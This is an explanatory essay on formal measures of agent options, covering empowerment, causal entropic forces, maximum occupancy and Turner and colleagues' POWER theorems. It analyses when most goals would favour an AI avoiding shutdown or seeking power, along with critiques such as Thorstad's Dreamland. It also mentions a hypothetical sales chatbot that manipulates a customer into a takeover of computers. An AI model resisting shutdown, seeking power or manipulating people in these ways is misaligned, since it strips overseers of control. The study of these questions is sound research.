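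The controller balanced the pole. When the pole leans too far, it will fall whatever the cart does, so empowerment is zero. Near the vertical, different pushes can send it to many different angles, so empowerment is higher. A pole that leans to one side while swinging back towards the vertical has up to 0.07 bits more empowerment than an upright one, but the cart can't hold the pole in that state, so the controller ends up balancing it. Nobody gave the controller balancing as a goal, but the experimenters chose to measure its influence by the angle of the pole.

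Jung and colleagues then tried harder problems. In one, an agent controlled a pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it in a single movement. Looking three actions ahead, the agent swung the pendulum back and forth to build up energy, raised it and kept it upright, much as a controller designed for that purpose would. Another agent kept a simulated bicycle from falling for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting positions. A third swung a two-part gymnast from hanging on a bar up into a handstand. It was helped by having a ready-made balancing action among its three actions, although that action works only very close to the handstand.

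They also tested an agent that had to learn how the pendulum behaved. It needed 3 practice episodes, while RMAX, a standard learning method that was given an explicit cost to minimise, needed between 23 and 165, depending on how finely it divided the possible states. RMAX eventually did somewhat better on that cost. The empowerment agent learned faster partly because its model generalised smoothly from a few observations, while RMAX had to visit nearly every cell of a grid and learn the cost as well.

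Jung and colleagues describe all these control problems as "survival-type scenarios", in which the agent has to avoid states it can't recover from. A bicycle can't recover from falling over, so a rule against entering such states keeps it upright. The experiments show that such a rule can replace a hand-written goal when the designer mainly wants to avoid failure.

Empowerment can also guide the design of an agent's body. Klyubin and colleagues simulated the evolution of sensors for an agent on a grid with a signal at its centre, using empowerment over four steps as the measure of fitness. Up to 11 squares from the signal, the best sensors were compact clusters of detectors that showed roughly where the agent was relative to the signal. At 12 squares or more, the best sensors were thin arcs that showed only the signal's direction.

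### Forces towards more possible futures

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, approach the same idea from physics. Some physical forces arise because there are more ways for a system to be in one condition than in another. A stretched rubber band pulls back partly because its long molecules have many more ways to be tangled than to be straight. Physicists write such a force as F = T∇S, where S is entropy, ∇S points in the direction entropy rises fastest, and the temperature T scales the force.

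Wissner-Gross and Freer replace the entropy of the system's present condition with the entropy of the paths it might follow over a period τ:

F = T_c ∇S_c(X, τ), with S_c(X, τ) = −k_B Σ Pr(path | X) ln Pr(path | X).

X is the present state, and the sum (strictly an integral) runs over all paths that start there. T_c is a temperature-like number that sets the strength of the force, and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. The entropy S_c is large when many different futures are about equally likely, so the force pushes the system towards states with more varied futures.

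Wissner-Gross and Freer applied the force in four computer simulations. A particle in a box moved to the centre, the point furthest from the walls. A cart swung a hanging pole upright and kept it there. In the third, a large disc represented an animal, and a small disc lay in a tube too narrow for the large one to enter. The large disc knocked a second small disc into the tube, which freed the first. In the fourth, two discs in separate compartments pulled on both ends of a string in time with each other and brought an object within reach. Wissner-Gross and Freer present the last two results as tool use and social cooperation arising from a simple physical process.

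The behaviour appeared only when the force was strong enough to overcome the system's own dynamics and the period τ was long enough. For the pole, τ had to be longer than the time needed to swing through a half-circle.

Physics doesn't require this force. As the science writer Ball (2013) pointed out, the researchers imposed it on their particles, though they suggest that natural selection might favour objects that behave this way. Salge and colleagues see the force as a possible physical forerunner of empowerment. But that would depend on deriving from basic thermodynamics a more general principle, that systems tend to produce entropy as fast as they can, and they report that attempts to derive it had failed.

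A more serious objection is that the force as defined should be zero in these simulations. Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, a short reply to the paper, treats time as a series of small steps. In each step the system moves in a predictable way and also receives a random kick. The entropy of a whole path is the sum of the entropies of its steps, and each step's entropy depends only on the size of the kick. The kicks are the same size everywhere in the simulations, so a path starting at the wall has the same entropy as one starting in the middle of the box. S_c therefore has no slope, and no force pushes the particle to the centre.

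Kappen considers several ways around the problem. Walls that absorbed the particle would make a difference, but the paper specifies walls that it bounces off, and he argues that a path that bounces is the mirror image of one that would have carried on. If time is continuous, the entropy is infinite unless it is measured relative to some reference motion, which the paper doesn't specify. He allows that the force might not vanish if the calculation left out part of the system's state, which he thinks might explain the tool and the string but not the particle or the pole. Kappen argues that the published definition can't explain why the simulated objects moved as reported, though he doesn't deny that they did. This makes the simulations weak evidence for the principle.

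Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, a psychologist and a computer scientist, criticised the work in the *New Yorker* on different grounds. A video for Wissner-Gross's start-up, Entropica, had predicted uses in social networking, military deployment and financial investment. Marcus and Davis replied that one-size-fits-all solutions almost never work. Ball (2013), in *Stuck in the middle again*, had at first objected to their article, but after seeing the video he conceded that they were mainly attacking claims made outside the paper. He still found the paper itself interesting and soberly presented. Their criticism of those claims seems fair, because four small simulations, each with an obvious way to open up more movement, are little evidence that the method could run an investment fund.

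### Rewarding variety in action

Both of these measures value having many possible futures. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that agents should also make use of them. Under their maximum occupancy principle, an agent tries to take as varied a path through actions and states as it can over its whole future. The value of a state s is

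V(s) = the expected sum of γᵗ [α H(A|sₜ) + β H(S′|sₜ, aₜ)] over all times t.

H(A|sₜ) is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the agent's action at time t, and H(S′|sₜ, aₜ) is the entropy of the next state once the agent has acted. The weights α and β set how much each entropy counts, and γ is the discount factor. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that entropy is the only measure of this sort that gives more credit for rarer paths, changes smoothly with their probability and adds up over time. In most of their experiments they set α to 1 and β to 0, so that only the entropy of the agent's actions counted.

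Two Doors gives a simple example, with those weights and γ at 0.9. A room offers no further choices and has a value of 0. In the corridor, the agent does best to pick each of the three rooms equally often, for a value of ln 3 (1.58 bits). At the junction, it should choose each door with probability proportional to e raised to γ times the value of what lies behind it. This exponential is 1 for the left door and 3^0.9, or 2.69, for the right, so the agent goes right about 73% of the time.

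The other 27% of the time, it goes left into room A and immediately gives up all its options. An empowerment maximiser never does this. The occupancy principle rewards variety, including going left, so the agent accepts some loss of later choices to make its current choice less predictable.

Such an agent still strongly avoids dead ends when they would cut off a long future. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues put one in a world of four rooms, each with a small food source in a corner. It used a unit of energy at every step and died if it ran out. It roamed through all four rooms but went almost straight to food when its energy was low. An agent rewarded for food stayed near one source most of the time, even though the researchers made it act at random often enough that its survival matched the first agent's. An agent that moved entirely at random soon starved.

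In another simulation, a mouse had to reach food while a cat chased it. The occupancy-maximising mouse led the cat around an obstacle to clear the way to the food, and ran clockwise about as often as anticlockwise. A mouse rewarded only for staying alive used the clockwise route about 90% of the time. The researchers also trained a simulated four-legged robot with no reward, and it learned to walk, jump and spin without falling.

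Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared their principle with empowerment in two of these settings. In the four rooms, an agent that maximised empowerment over the next five steps went back and forth between the middle of a room and a food source. On the cart, the empowerment-maximising agent held the pole close to upright, while the occupancy-maximising agent swung it from side to side without reaching the 36-degree tilt that counted as a fall. They regard the swinging as an advantage because they want to explain why animals are playful and hard to predict. Someone who wanted a robot to be ready for instructions would probably prefer the agent that kept returning to the middle of the room.

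### Variety that the agent doesn't control

The measures differ most when chance causes much of the variety in an agent's future. The table gives the score in bits on each measure for three versions of the corridor in Two Doors, each with three levers. In the first, each lever opens a different room. In the second, every lever sends the agent to a room chosen by lottery. In the third, every lever opens room B. Path entropy is calculated over rooms only, for an agent that pulls levers at random.

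| Measure | A lever for each room | Lottery | All levers open B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 1.58 | 0 | 0 |
| Path entropy, as in causal entropic forces | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0 |
| Maximum occupancy, β = 0 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Maximum occupancy, β = 1 | 1.58 | 3.17 | 1.58 |
| Maximum occupancy, β = −1 | 1.58 | 0 | 1.58 |

All five scores agree when the levers work, but they measure different things. Path entropy also gives the lottery a full score, because it doesn't distinguish variety the agent chooses from variety that happens by chance. The occupancy principle rewards pulling different levers even when they all do the same thing, and with β at 1 it gives the lottery the highest score of any corridor.

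Empowerment gives the right answer here for a robot that will learn its job later. If the job turns out to require room C, the robot can't reliably get there through either the lottery or the levers that open B. The option value described earlier came from being able to act on new information, and a robot can do that only to the extent that its actions determine what happens.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found the same attraction to chance when they made one of the four rooms noisy, so that an agent inside it jumped to a random neighbouring square whatever it tried to do. With β above 0, agents tended to spend more time in the noisy room as β increased. Agents that gave more weight to the future spent less time there, because they couldn't control their movements well enough to get food reliably.

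In a related experiment, an agent could open or close a fence that confined a randomly wandering pet. The agent left the fence open about half the time with β at 0, and almost all the time with β at 1. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism. But the agent's state included the pet's position, so a free pet made the next state harder to predict. The measure assigns value to the pet's freedom for that reason, as it does to the noisy room.

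Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, relates these proposals by describing each as maximising some kind of entropy under a different constraint. The formula for empowerment, H(S) − H(S|A), shows this. H(S) rewards a variety of outcomes, and subtracting H(S|A) removes the part of that variety that the agent's actions don't account for. An agent can therefore raise its empowerment by making more outcomes possible or by making its actions more reliable. The same quantity equals H(A) − H(A|S), the variety of the agent's actions minus the part an observer couldn't work out from their results.

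Causal entropic forces have no term for control. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) adds one by generalising empowerment to different lengths of action and observation. In one special case, the agent chooses only one action, and the calculation measures how that action changes the path that follows. This gives a "kicked" version of causal entropic forcing, which leaves out all the variability that the agent doesn't control.

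Kiefer notes that a negative β can also bring the occupancy principle closer to empowerment, because the agent then avoids unpredictable results while still varying its actions, though he adds that this goes against the spirit of the principle. The result is still an approximation, as the last row of the table shows. With β at −1, the lottery scores 0, as it should, but three levers that all open room B still score 1.58 bits. The formula subtracts uncertainty about outcomes from the variety of actions, which equals the mutual information only if the actions are as varied as their outcomes. In one of his derivations, Kiefer writes empowerment's mutual information in this mixed form, which would also give a positive score to levers that make no difference.

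Kiefer doubts that the published comparison shows much about the principle in general. In most of the experiments β was 0, so the agents maximised only the variety of their actions, and the agents could always see the whole state of their world. He also questions why an agent that maximises entropy should want to stay alive. In the simulations, a dead agent has no entropy because it remains in one state forever. In reality a dead body decays, which raises physical entropy, so death "ought to be *attractive*" to an agent that pursued entropy without limit.

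Kiefer argues that the simulations already contain a constraint, because the designer has divided the world into an agent with actions and an environment with states. Death scores zero because it ends the agent's actions, and the calculation doesn't count what happens to its remains. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues can reasonably reply that they never proposed maximising physical entropy, which is a different quantity from the entropy of a chosen set of actions. But Kiefer is right that the agent's apparent will to live depends on which actions and states the designer included.

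## Which options count

To count an agent's options, we first have to decide when two outcomes are different enough to be separate options. This was easy in Two Doors, because each room is a separate place, but it is harder in most real choices. A robot that can put a cup anywhere on a shelf has one option if only the shelf matters, and thousands if every millimetre does. Economists met this problem when they tried to rank menus by how much freedom each menu gives people.

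### Why three simple axioms lead to counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms for comparing the freedom that menus offer. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, restates them in roughly this form:

1. All menus with a single option offer the same freedom, whatever the option is.
2. A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
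3. Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing one from both, doesn't change which menu offers more freedom.

Pattanaik and Xu proved that only one ranking satisfies all three, which is to count the options and put the longer menu first.

The proof swaps options one at a time. By the first axiom, {A} and {C} offer equal freedom. By the third, they remain equal when B is added to both, so {A, B} equals {B, C}. Adding C to {B} and {D} likewise shows that {B, C} equals {C, D}. So {A, B} equals {C, D}, although they share no options. Further swaps show that any two menus of the same size are equal. If one menu is longer, options can be removed from it until the sizes match, and the second and third axioms together imply that each removal reduces freedom. The shortened menu equals the other one, so the full menu must have offered more.

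Together the axioms have odd results, though each sounds harmless. Suppose a traveller who can already use a blue car gains the use of a red one. Her menu grows by one option, just as it would if she had gained the use of a train. Pattanaik and Xu themselves raised this problem, as Basteck and Lojkine (2025) note in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*. The first axiom implies that a red car alone and a train alone offer equal freedom, and the third implies that they still do when the blue car is added to each.

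The economist Amartya Sen objected that extra options add little freedom if they are worthless or nearly the same as those already available. Foster explains that in Sen's own work on freedom, what matters is whether people can live in ways they "value and have reason to value". Gustafsson states a similar condition in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*. Adding an option doesn't increase the intrinsic value of the freedom on offer if every rational person would have to rank it below all the existing ones. Counting options violates this condition because it gives every added option the same weight.

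Foster weakened the axioms in turn to find which one is responsible for the result. If adding a second option is only required not to reduce freedom, one other ranking becomes possible, in which all menus are equal. If, in addition, the third axiom covers only adding options and not removing them, the ranking may count options up to some limit and ignore any beyond it. None of these changes lets the ranking depend on what the options are. Foster therefore attributes the result to the first axiom, under which having only one option gives the same freedom whatever that option is.

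Foster also partly defends counting options. If nothing distinguishes one option from another, there is little to do except count them. The objection that counting ignores quality has force only once somebody knows what the chooser might want. Foster's defence therefore applies to an agent with no goal, which helps explain why researchers who design such agents end up with measures that resemble counts.

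### Counting only differences that could matter

Basteck and Lojkine address this by starting from a list of preferences the person might have. They treat two outcomes as the same if she would be indifferent between them under every preference on the list, and they count only outcomes she would obtain under at least one. If none of these preferences depends on colour, two cars that differ only in colour count as one option. A car she would not choose under any preference on the list does not count.

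This handles exact duplicates but not near ones. If a single preference on the list favours red, the red car counts as a whole extra option, however unlikely that preference is. Kreps's formula for the value of a menu does better because it weights each possible taste by its probability. In Two Doors, a corridor leading to three unrelated rooms was worth 3/4 on average to an agent that learns each room's worth and doesn't discount the future. If B and C always have the same worth, the corridor is worth only 2/3, as if it led to two rooms. If they have the same worth nine times in ten and are otherwise unrelated, it is worth 0.675. The third room adds less than 0.01, though a count would still include it as a full option.

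Counting and Kreps's formula agree in one case. Foster describes a proposal by Kenneth Arrow, who gave each possible preference a probability and averaged the utility of the best option. This can rank menus in the same order as counting when every ranking of the options is equally likely. Basteck and Lojkine similarly prove that if a person is equally likely to have any strict ranking of the outcomes, a longer menu gives her a better chance of getting one she ranks highly. So counting is a good guide to value for someone whose taste for one option reveals nothing about her taste for any other, but very few people's tastes for a red car and a blue one are unrelated in this way.

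### Splitting a room into states

The same difficulty affects agents in a Markov decision process, where the modeller decides what the states are. Suppose the floor of room A has ten tiles, and the agent can step onto any of them and stay there. If the modeller redraws Two Doors with a state for each tile, there are ten final states on the left and three on the right. A count of states now favours the left door, even though the building hasn't changed.

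If each state has an independent worth, the prediction about agents with unknown goals changes too. In the original drawing, the best room is equally likely to be any of the four, so an agent that knows their worths goes right three times in four. With the tiles, it goes right only three times in thirteen. The second figure is correct for agents that care which tile they stand on as much as which room they are in, but badly wrong for agents that don't notice tiles.

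Critics made this objection to Turner and colleagues' theorems about power. One critic imagined a student who describes every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the contents of the blog, no two histories lead to the same state, and the map becomes a tree that branches equally at every point. All states then have equal power, which Turner and colleagues define as how well an agent could do from a state, on average over many reward functions.

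Turner replies in *MDPs are not subjective* with the example of the video game Pac-Man. Most reward functions favour avoiding the ghosts, because being caught leads to a "game over" state that the player can't leave. Anyone can check how many states there are, because they are determined by the rules of the game and the encoding of the program's observations, such as the set of possible game screens. A critic therefore can't just assert that "game over" is secretly 5 googolplex different states. If the encoding did distinguish that many ways of losing, designers could write reward functions that preferred some of them to others, and the best policy for most reward functions would be to die immediately.

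A commenter on the forum version of the post, *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, argues that this only moves the choice earlier, because somebody has to choose the code. A cruder Pac-Man could have just three states: the start, being caught by the ghost, and escaping for good. Escaping would then leave no more options open than being caught. Turner accepts that a task can have more than one code. He proposes that forecasters consider which codes designers are likely to use and which goals they are likely to give each agent, then apply the theorem to each case. He finds it plausible that the choice of code will make little difference in practice, but doesn't claim to have shown it.

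They then discuss a sales chatbot. If its state is all the text written so far, and it can keep writing even after the customer closes the browser, every state has equal power. Turner concludes that most goals give the chatbot no reason to write one thing rather than another, since nothing in the world can reduce its ability to produce text. Another commenter objects that a chatbot rewarded for payments might do best by writing something that manipulates the customer into starting a process that takes over most internet-connected computers. Turner replies that this is one particular goal, and the prediction was about most goals.

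Both can be right. The theorem gives no reason to expect the chatbot to seek power under this description of the states, but it also doesn't show that a chatbot that wants money won't. A goal about payments depends on a few features of the world and ignores most details of the text, so it isn't a typical assignment of rewards to strings. Turner's reply works well for Pac-Man, where the designers fix both the states and the rewards. The reply is less useful for an agent that forms its own picture of the world, because the agent's goals may depend on distinctions that aren't in the designers' code.

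### Changing the sensors

Empowerment avoids some of this trouble because it ignores differences that the agent can't sense, such as the contents of a blog it can't read. But the choice of sensors matters as much as the choice of states did. The definition in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) makes this explicit by including an "output lens", a rule that assigns each state to one of a limited number of readings. Empowerment can be calculated only after someone has chosen a starting state, a number of steps and a lens.

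Three lenses each give a different result for Two Doors with the tiled floor. The table shows the agent's empowerment in bits, looking one action ahead, just after it goes through each door.

| What the agent senses | Inside room A | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Only whether it went left or right | 0 | 0 |
| Which room it is in | 0 | 1.58 |
| Which room it is in, and which tile in A | 3.32 | 1.58 |

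An agent that compares these figures has no preference between the doors in the first case, goes right in the second and goes left in the third. Adding a sensor to its feet alone reverses its choice, even though it could already step on the tiles without one.

The outcomes that count as options need not include everything the agent can sense. According to *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), early work treated the agent as if it could see the whole state of the world. In the paper's own experiments, the agent uses all its sensors to work out its present situation, but its empowerment depends only on where it could end up. It therefore tries to keep many places within reach and is indifferent to anything else it might change. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) likewise measures influence over a sensed part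 of the future state, because an agent "need not care about its entire future state".

Measuring only location is a sensible choice, but it brings in part of a goal, because the designer has decided that places matter and that, say, room temperature doesn't. This is probably right for a delivery robot, but for one that might end up looking after a greenhouse, it leaves out the options the owner will need most.

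In animals, evolution may determine which options count. The 2014 paper describes simulations in which every sensor carried a penalty. Some sensors reliably disappeared, while others provided enough empowerment to outweigh the penalty. However, this process selects sensors that register many effects of the agent's actions, whether or not that information is useful. For example, a foot that can tell ten identical tiles apart scores very well.

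### Dreamland

Thorstad uses the dependence on states to attack the argument that most goals favour avoiding shutdown. He begins with a map from Turner and colleagues' paper, in which an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down. Each room has several states for the agent to move between, but shutdown is a single state that leads only to itself. Turner and colleagues prove that if one region contains a relabelled copy of everything a second region offers, then entering the first is best for at least as many reward functions as entering the second. Both rooms contain a copy of shutdown, so most goals favour entering a room over shutting down.

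Thorstad then replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step, but it can never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep, and affects no one outside Dreamland. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything in either room. By the same theorem, most goals now favour going to Dreamland.

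Someone who relies on the theorem could accept this result, but Thorstad says the danger would then be easy to remove. If designers can't persuade most agents to shut down, they can tell the agents about Dreamland instead, and the agents will go there and count sheep forever.

The alternative is to say that a sophisticated agent would notice that the states in Dreamland are all much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer, but he argues that it gives up the original case for shutdown avoidance, which depended on shutdown being one state and the rooms being several. If an agent would treat a thousand dream states much like one shutdown state, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do.

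It is still the better answer, because under real goals the worths of relabelled states are related. Suppose a third door in Two Doors leads to a Dreamland with 96 final states, while the other doors lead to the usual four rooms. If all 100 states have independent worths, 96% of agents choose Dreamland. If the dream states always share one worth, only 20% do, the same as if the door led to a single room. Small differences between the dream states would raise the figure slightly above 20%.

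Part of the argument about shutdown survives if we accept this answer. Omohundro's chess-playing robot resists being switched off because it can't play chess when it is off. It can't play chess in Dreamland either, no matter how many kinds of sheep it could count there, so it has the same reason to stay out. But this reasoning assumes a goal about something outside Dreamland. The theorem was supposed to show that most goals favour staying active without assuming what the goals are about, and counting states can't show that if the states are near copies of each other.

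Thorstad makes a related point about his own character. Suppose he can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and he values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber. If he could also blackmail or murder her, most ways of shuffling his values among the four outcomes would favour a crime. Yet adding crimes to the list barely makes him more likely to commit one, because his values weren't assigned at random. The example is strongest for an agent that has learned its values reasonably well. How far it applies to a machine depends on the machine's training, which the map of states doesn't show.

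### Small worlds and grand worlds

A description of an outcome can also leave out how the agent reached it. Gallow, adapting terms from the statistician Leonard Savage, calls a decision a small-world decision if at least one outcome could result from more than one available act. In a grand-world decision, no two acts can lead to the same outcome, because each outcome's description includes what the agent did. The agent may then care about the act as well as its result.

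His example is an agent called Sia. For each possible outcome, she has an act that is certain to bring it about. She also has an uncertain act that might lead to any of them. If Sia cares only about the outcomes, the uncertain act can never be better than all the others, because she can choose the outcome she likes best. In the grand-world version, she might prefer not to know what the future holds, and the uncertain act could then be her best option.

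Gallow argues that forecasts about real machines should use grand worlds. Suppose Sia wants above all to calculate the digits of pi, and could pause the calculation to turn humanity's atoms into something more useful to her. A forecaster shouldn't assume from the start that she wouldn't mind pausing. Gallow notes that many formal studies of instrumental convergence, including Turner and colleagues', assume small worlds.

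The choice of description affects how strongly agents' preferences favour open options. In a modified version of Two Doors, the left door leads to room B, while the right door still leads to B, C and D. If agents care only about the room they end up in and don't mind delay, two-thirds prefer the right door, and the remaining third, whose favourite room is B, are indifferent. In a grand-world description, entering B from the left and entering it through the corridor are separate outcomes. If these have independent worths, a quarter of agents prefer the left door.

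But independence is hard to believe here, as it was in Dreamland, because an agent that loves room B when it enters through one door will probably like it through the other. If the route instead makes only a tiny difference, equally likely to favour either door, it affects the choice only for agents whose favourite room is B. About half of them go left, or about one agent in six overall. The share of agents that go left is therefore zero, a sixth or a quarter, depending on how the observer describes the outcomes and how closely related their values are.

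Gallow's own results assume that Sia's desires for different outcomes are independent, so an observer who learns how much she wants one outcome learns nothing about how much she wants any other. He presents this as a way of avoiding bias about an alien mind, and it does avoid assuming that Sia shares human ideas of which outcomes are similar. But it also excludes most of the goals that writers on this subject use as examples. A machine that wants only paperclips is indifferent between any two outcomes with the same number of paperclips, however much they differ in other ways. If the worth of every outcome were drawn independently from a continuous range, the chance of such a goal would be zero.

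## The proof that most goals favour states with more options

Turner and colleagues can say what most goals favour without drawing goals at random. They take any reward function, rearrange its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting goals favour each action. Their theorems about these counts hold whether the original goal assigns arbitrary rewards to states or simply rewards having paperclips, although most rearrangements of the paperclip goal have nothing to do with paperclips.

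### Average success as a measure of power

The proof starts from a definition of power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For a given reward function R, the optimal value V\*(s) is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect if it starts in state s and acts as well as possible. Averaging this value over many reward functions shows how good a starting point the state is for goals in general. With two corrections, the average becomes Turner and colleagues' measure, which they write in capitals:

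POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) E[V\*(s) − R(s)].

E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets the reward for its present state whatever it does next, so that reward doesn't measure its control over the future. The result is rescaled because the total grows without limit as γ approaches 1. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10 if γ is 0.9 and to 1,000 if γ is 0.999. Multiplying by 1 − γ turns the total into an average per step, and dividing by γ cancels the discount caused by the one-step wait before the first reward that counts.

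In room A of Two Doors, the agent collects the same reward forever, so the room's POWER is its expected reward, 1/2. From the corridor, the agent can collect the best of three rewards forever, so the corridor's POWER is 3/4. Neither figure depends on γ, but the junction's POWER does, because the rooms on the right are a step further away. It approaches 4/5, the average of the best of four draws, as γ approaches 1.

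The figures of 1/2 and 3/4 also came up when the agent learned the rooms' worths in the corridor, because POWER assumes that the agent knows its goal whenever it acts. Its formula finds the best policy for each reward function separately and then averages the results. Kreps's formula for the value of a menu has the same structure, with tastes in place of goals. POWER is therefore a good measure of flexibility for a household robot that will learn its goal on reaching a state, before it has to choose anything there. For a robot that will never learn its goal, the corridor is worth only 1/2, but the corridor's POWER is still 3/4.

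POWER also depends on which reward functions go into the average. If they all rewarded only room A, A would have a POWER of 1 and the corridor would have 0. Turner and colleagues defined what it means for the corridor to have more power in general by counting rearrangements of the rewards.

### What "most" means

One possible goal in Two Doors gives a reward of 1 to room A and 0 to the other five states. Moving the 1 from state to state produces six goals. If the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, it goes left when the 1 is on A and right when the 1 is on B, C or D. When the 1 is on the junction or the corridor, the doors are equally good, because the agent can't stay in either place. So three of the six goals favour the right door, one favours the left and two favour neither.

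Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote. They say an action wins "for most" goals if, for every goal, at least as many of that goal's rearrangements favour the action as favour the alternative. This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most" because it allows ties. For example, a goal that rewards every state equally has only one arrangement, under which the two actions tie.

Turner and colleagues also apply the count to probability distributions over goals. The draws in Two Doors treat the four rooms alike, so exchanging those rooms leaves the distribution unchanged. If a distribution treats every state in the model alike, there is only one arrangement to count, and the theorem becomes an ordinary statement about averages or probabilities. Otherwise the count gives every arrangement equal weight, although they point out that designers may be more likely to specify some arrangements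 than others.

### Copies and the two theorems

The theorems apply when one set of futures contains a copy of another. A future here is the discounted time the agent spends in each state under a given policy. One set contains a copy of another if swapping some pairs of states turns every future in the smaller set into a future in the larger one.

Two Doors needs a small change to meet this condition exactly, because A is one step from the junction and the other rooms are two steps away. If the left door opens into a lobby that leads only to A, swapping the lobby with the corridor, and A with B, turns the only future on the left into one of the three on the right.

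The proof uses the same exchange. Suppose some goal makes the left door strictly better. If we exchange the rewards of the lobby and the corridor, and those of A and B, the right side offers everything the left side did before, so the right door becomes strictly better. Repeating the exchange restores the original goal, so different goals that favour the left door always become different goals that favour the right. Therefore, at least as many goals favour the right door as the left.

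Turner and colleagues use this kind of argument to prove two results, both for every discount factor:

- **More options give more POWER.** If the futures available from one state contain a copy of those available from another, the first state has at least as much POWER under most rearrangements.
- **Moving towards more options tends to be optimal.** If the futures that follow one action contain a copy of those that follow another, and the agent can't get to either region in any other way, then the first action is optimal under at least as many rearrangements.

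The first result means the proof can leave out futures in the smaller set that could never be the single best choice. One example is alternating forever between two rooms when the agent could instead stay in whichever it prefers.

The theorems differ in who doesn't know the goal. POWER measures how well placed an agent is if it will learn its goal later. The result about optimal actions covers a population of agents that already know their goals, although observers don't. The corridor's POWER doesn't affect such an agent's decision.

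Exact copies are hard to find in complicated environments, so Turner and colleagues also prove versions of the result for agents that maximise their long-run average reward. For these agents, only where they end up matters. The original Two Doors meets the conditions without the lobby, because the agent can settle in any of three rooms on the right but only one on the left.

With the original layout and draws, the fraction of agents that go right is 3γ/4, so it falls as agents become less patient. It is close to three in four when γ is close to 1, and 67.5% when γ is 0.9. When γ is below 2/3, most agents take the door with fewer options.

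### Left room, right room or shutdown

Turner and colleagues' example is the map that Thorstad adapted for Dreamland, with a left room, a right room and a shutdown state. In the right room, the agent can move between two states and settle in either. The left room also has two states, but the agent can settle only in the lower one. It can't stay in the upper one for two steps in a row, though it can alternate between the two.

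If the worths are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2. Either of the two states in the right room has 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. The lower state on the left has

(2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ),

which is about 0.59 when γ is 0.9. It falls between the others because an agent that prefers the upper state can be there only half the time.

A fully patient agent with worths drawn in this way goes right about 47% of the time, goes left 29% and shuts down 24%. About three-quarters of agents avoid shutdown, though no single choice has a majority. The theorems about POWER likewise compare states only in pairs. Most rearrangements give the right room more POWER than the left, and most give the left room more POWER than shutdown, but Turner and colleagues note that these needn't be the same rearrangements.

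Agents maximising average reward tend not to settle in any one particular state if they could settle in others. They may still visit that state, just as a robot that tends not to stay in the middle of a room forever may still walk through it. But an agent can't leave the shutdown state, so the only way to avoid ending up there is never to enter. This conclusion depends on representing shutdown as a single state, an assumption Thorstad challenges with Dreamland.

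Agents don't always tend to move towards POWER. In a counterexample from Turner and colleagues, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with 2/3, but going north-east is optimal for two-thirds of goals. In a variant of Two Doors with the same figures, a short corridor leads to B and C, and a long one leads to B, C and D. The long corridor has more POWER, but patient agents whose favourite is B or C take the short one because it gets them there sooner. Only those that want D take the long one. The theorem about optimal actions excludes this case because it covers only forks where each branch leads to places that the agent can't reach from the other.

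### Where POWER and empowerment disagree

Turner and colleagues' appendix describes small environments where they think empowerment gives the wrong answer. In one, the number of states the agent can reach alternates with each step added to the horizon, so its empowerment never converges. POWER, which uses a discount factor instead of a fixed horizon, does converge.

Another case compares two environments that work like two ways of ordering lunch and dinner. In the first, each lunch comes with a set dinner. In the second, the agent can combine any lunch with any dinner. At each meal, the agent has the same number of possible outcomes in both environments, so empowerment is equal at every horizon. But an agent that wants a particular lunch and a particular dinner can be sure of getting both only in the second environment, so POWER is higher there. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment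 might also be higher there if it measured the agent's influence on its whole path and not just on the final state.

The measures also treat unreliable actions differently. The slippery corridor described earlier has less empowerment than a corridor with two reliable rooms, but slightly more POWER (0.675 versus 0.667). Slipping reduces POWER less than it reduces empowerment because the wrong room is usually worth something too.

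POWER assumes that the agent finds the best policy, which has an awkward result. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, so by this measure anyone who can buy a ticket has the power to win. Turner and colleagues construct an environment with 10 to the power of 10 billion actions. One state leads reliably to either of two outcomes. Another can lead to any of three, but only one action leads to each of the first two, and all the other actions lead to the third. If each outcome's worth is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the second state has more POWER, 3/4 against 2/3. But an agent learning by trial and error will almost never find the two special actions, so for that agent the second state is worth only 1/2. Turner and colleagues therefore also define a version of POWER that uses the policy an agent would actually follow. Under this definition, an agent can gain power by learning as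 well as by moving to a better state.

### From staying switched on to taking resources

In these theorems, "power-seeking" includes some very mild behaviour. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Breaking the vase permanently removes options, so optimal policies tend not to break it straight away. Keeping the vase intact counts as seeking POWER in the same sense as avoiding shutdown.

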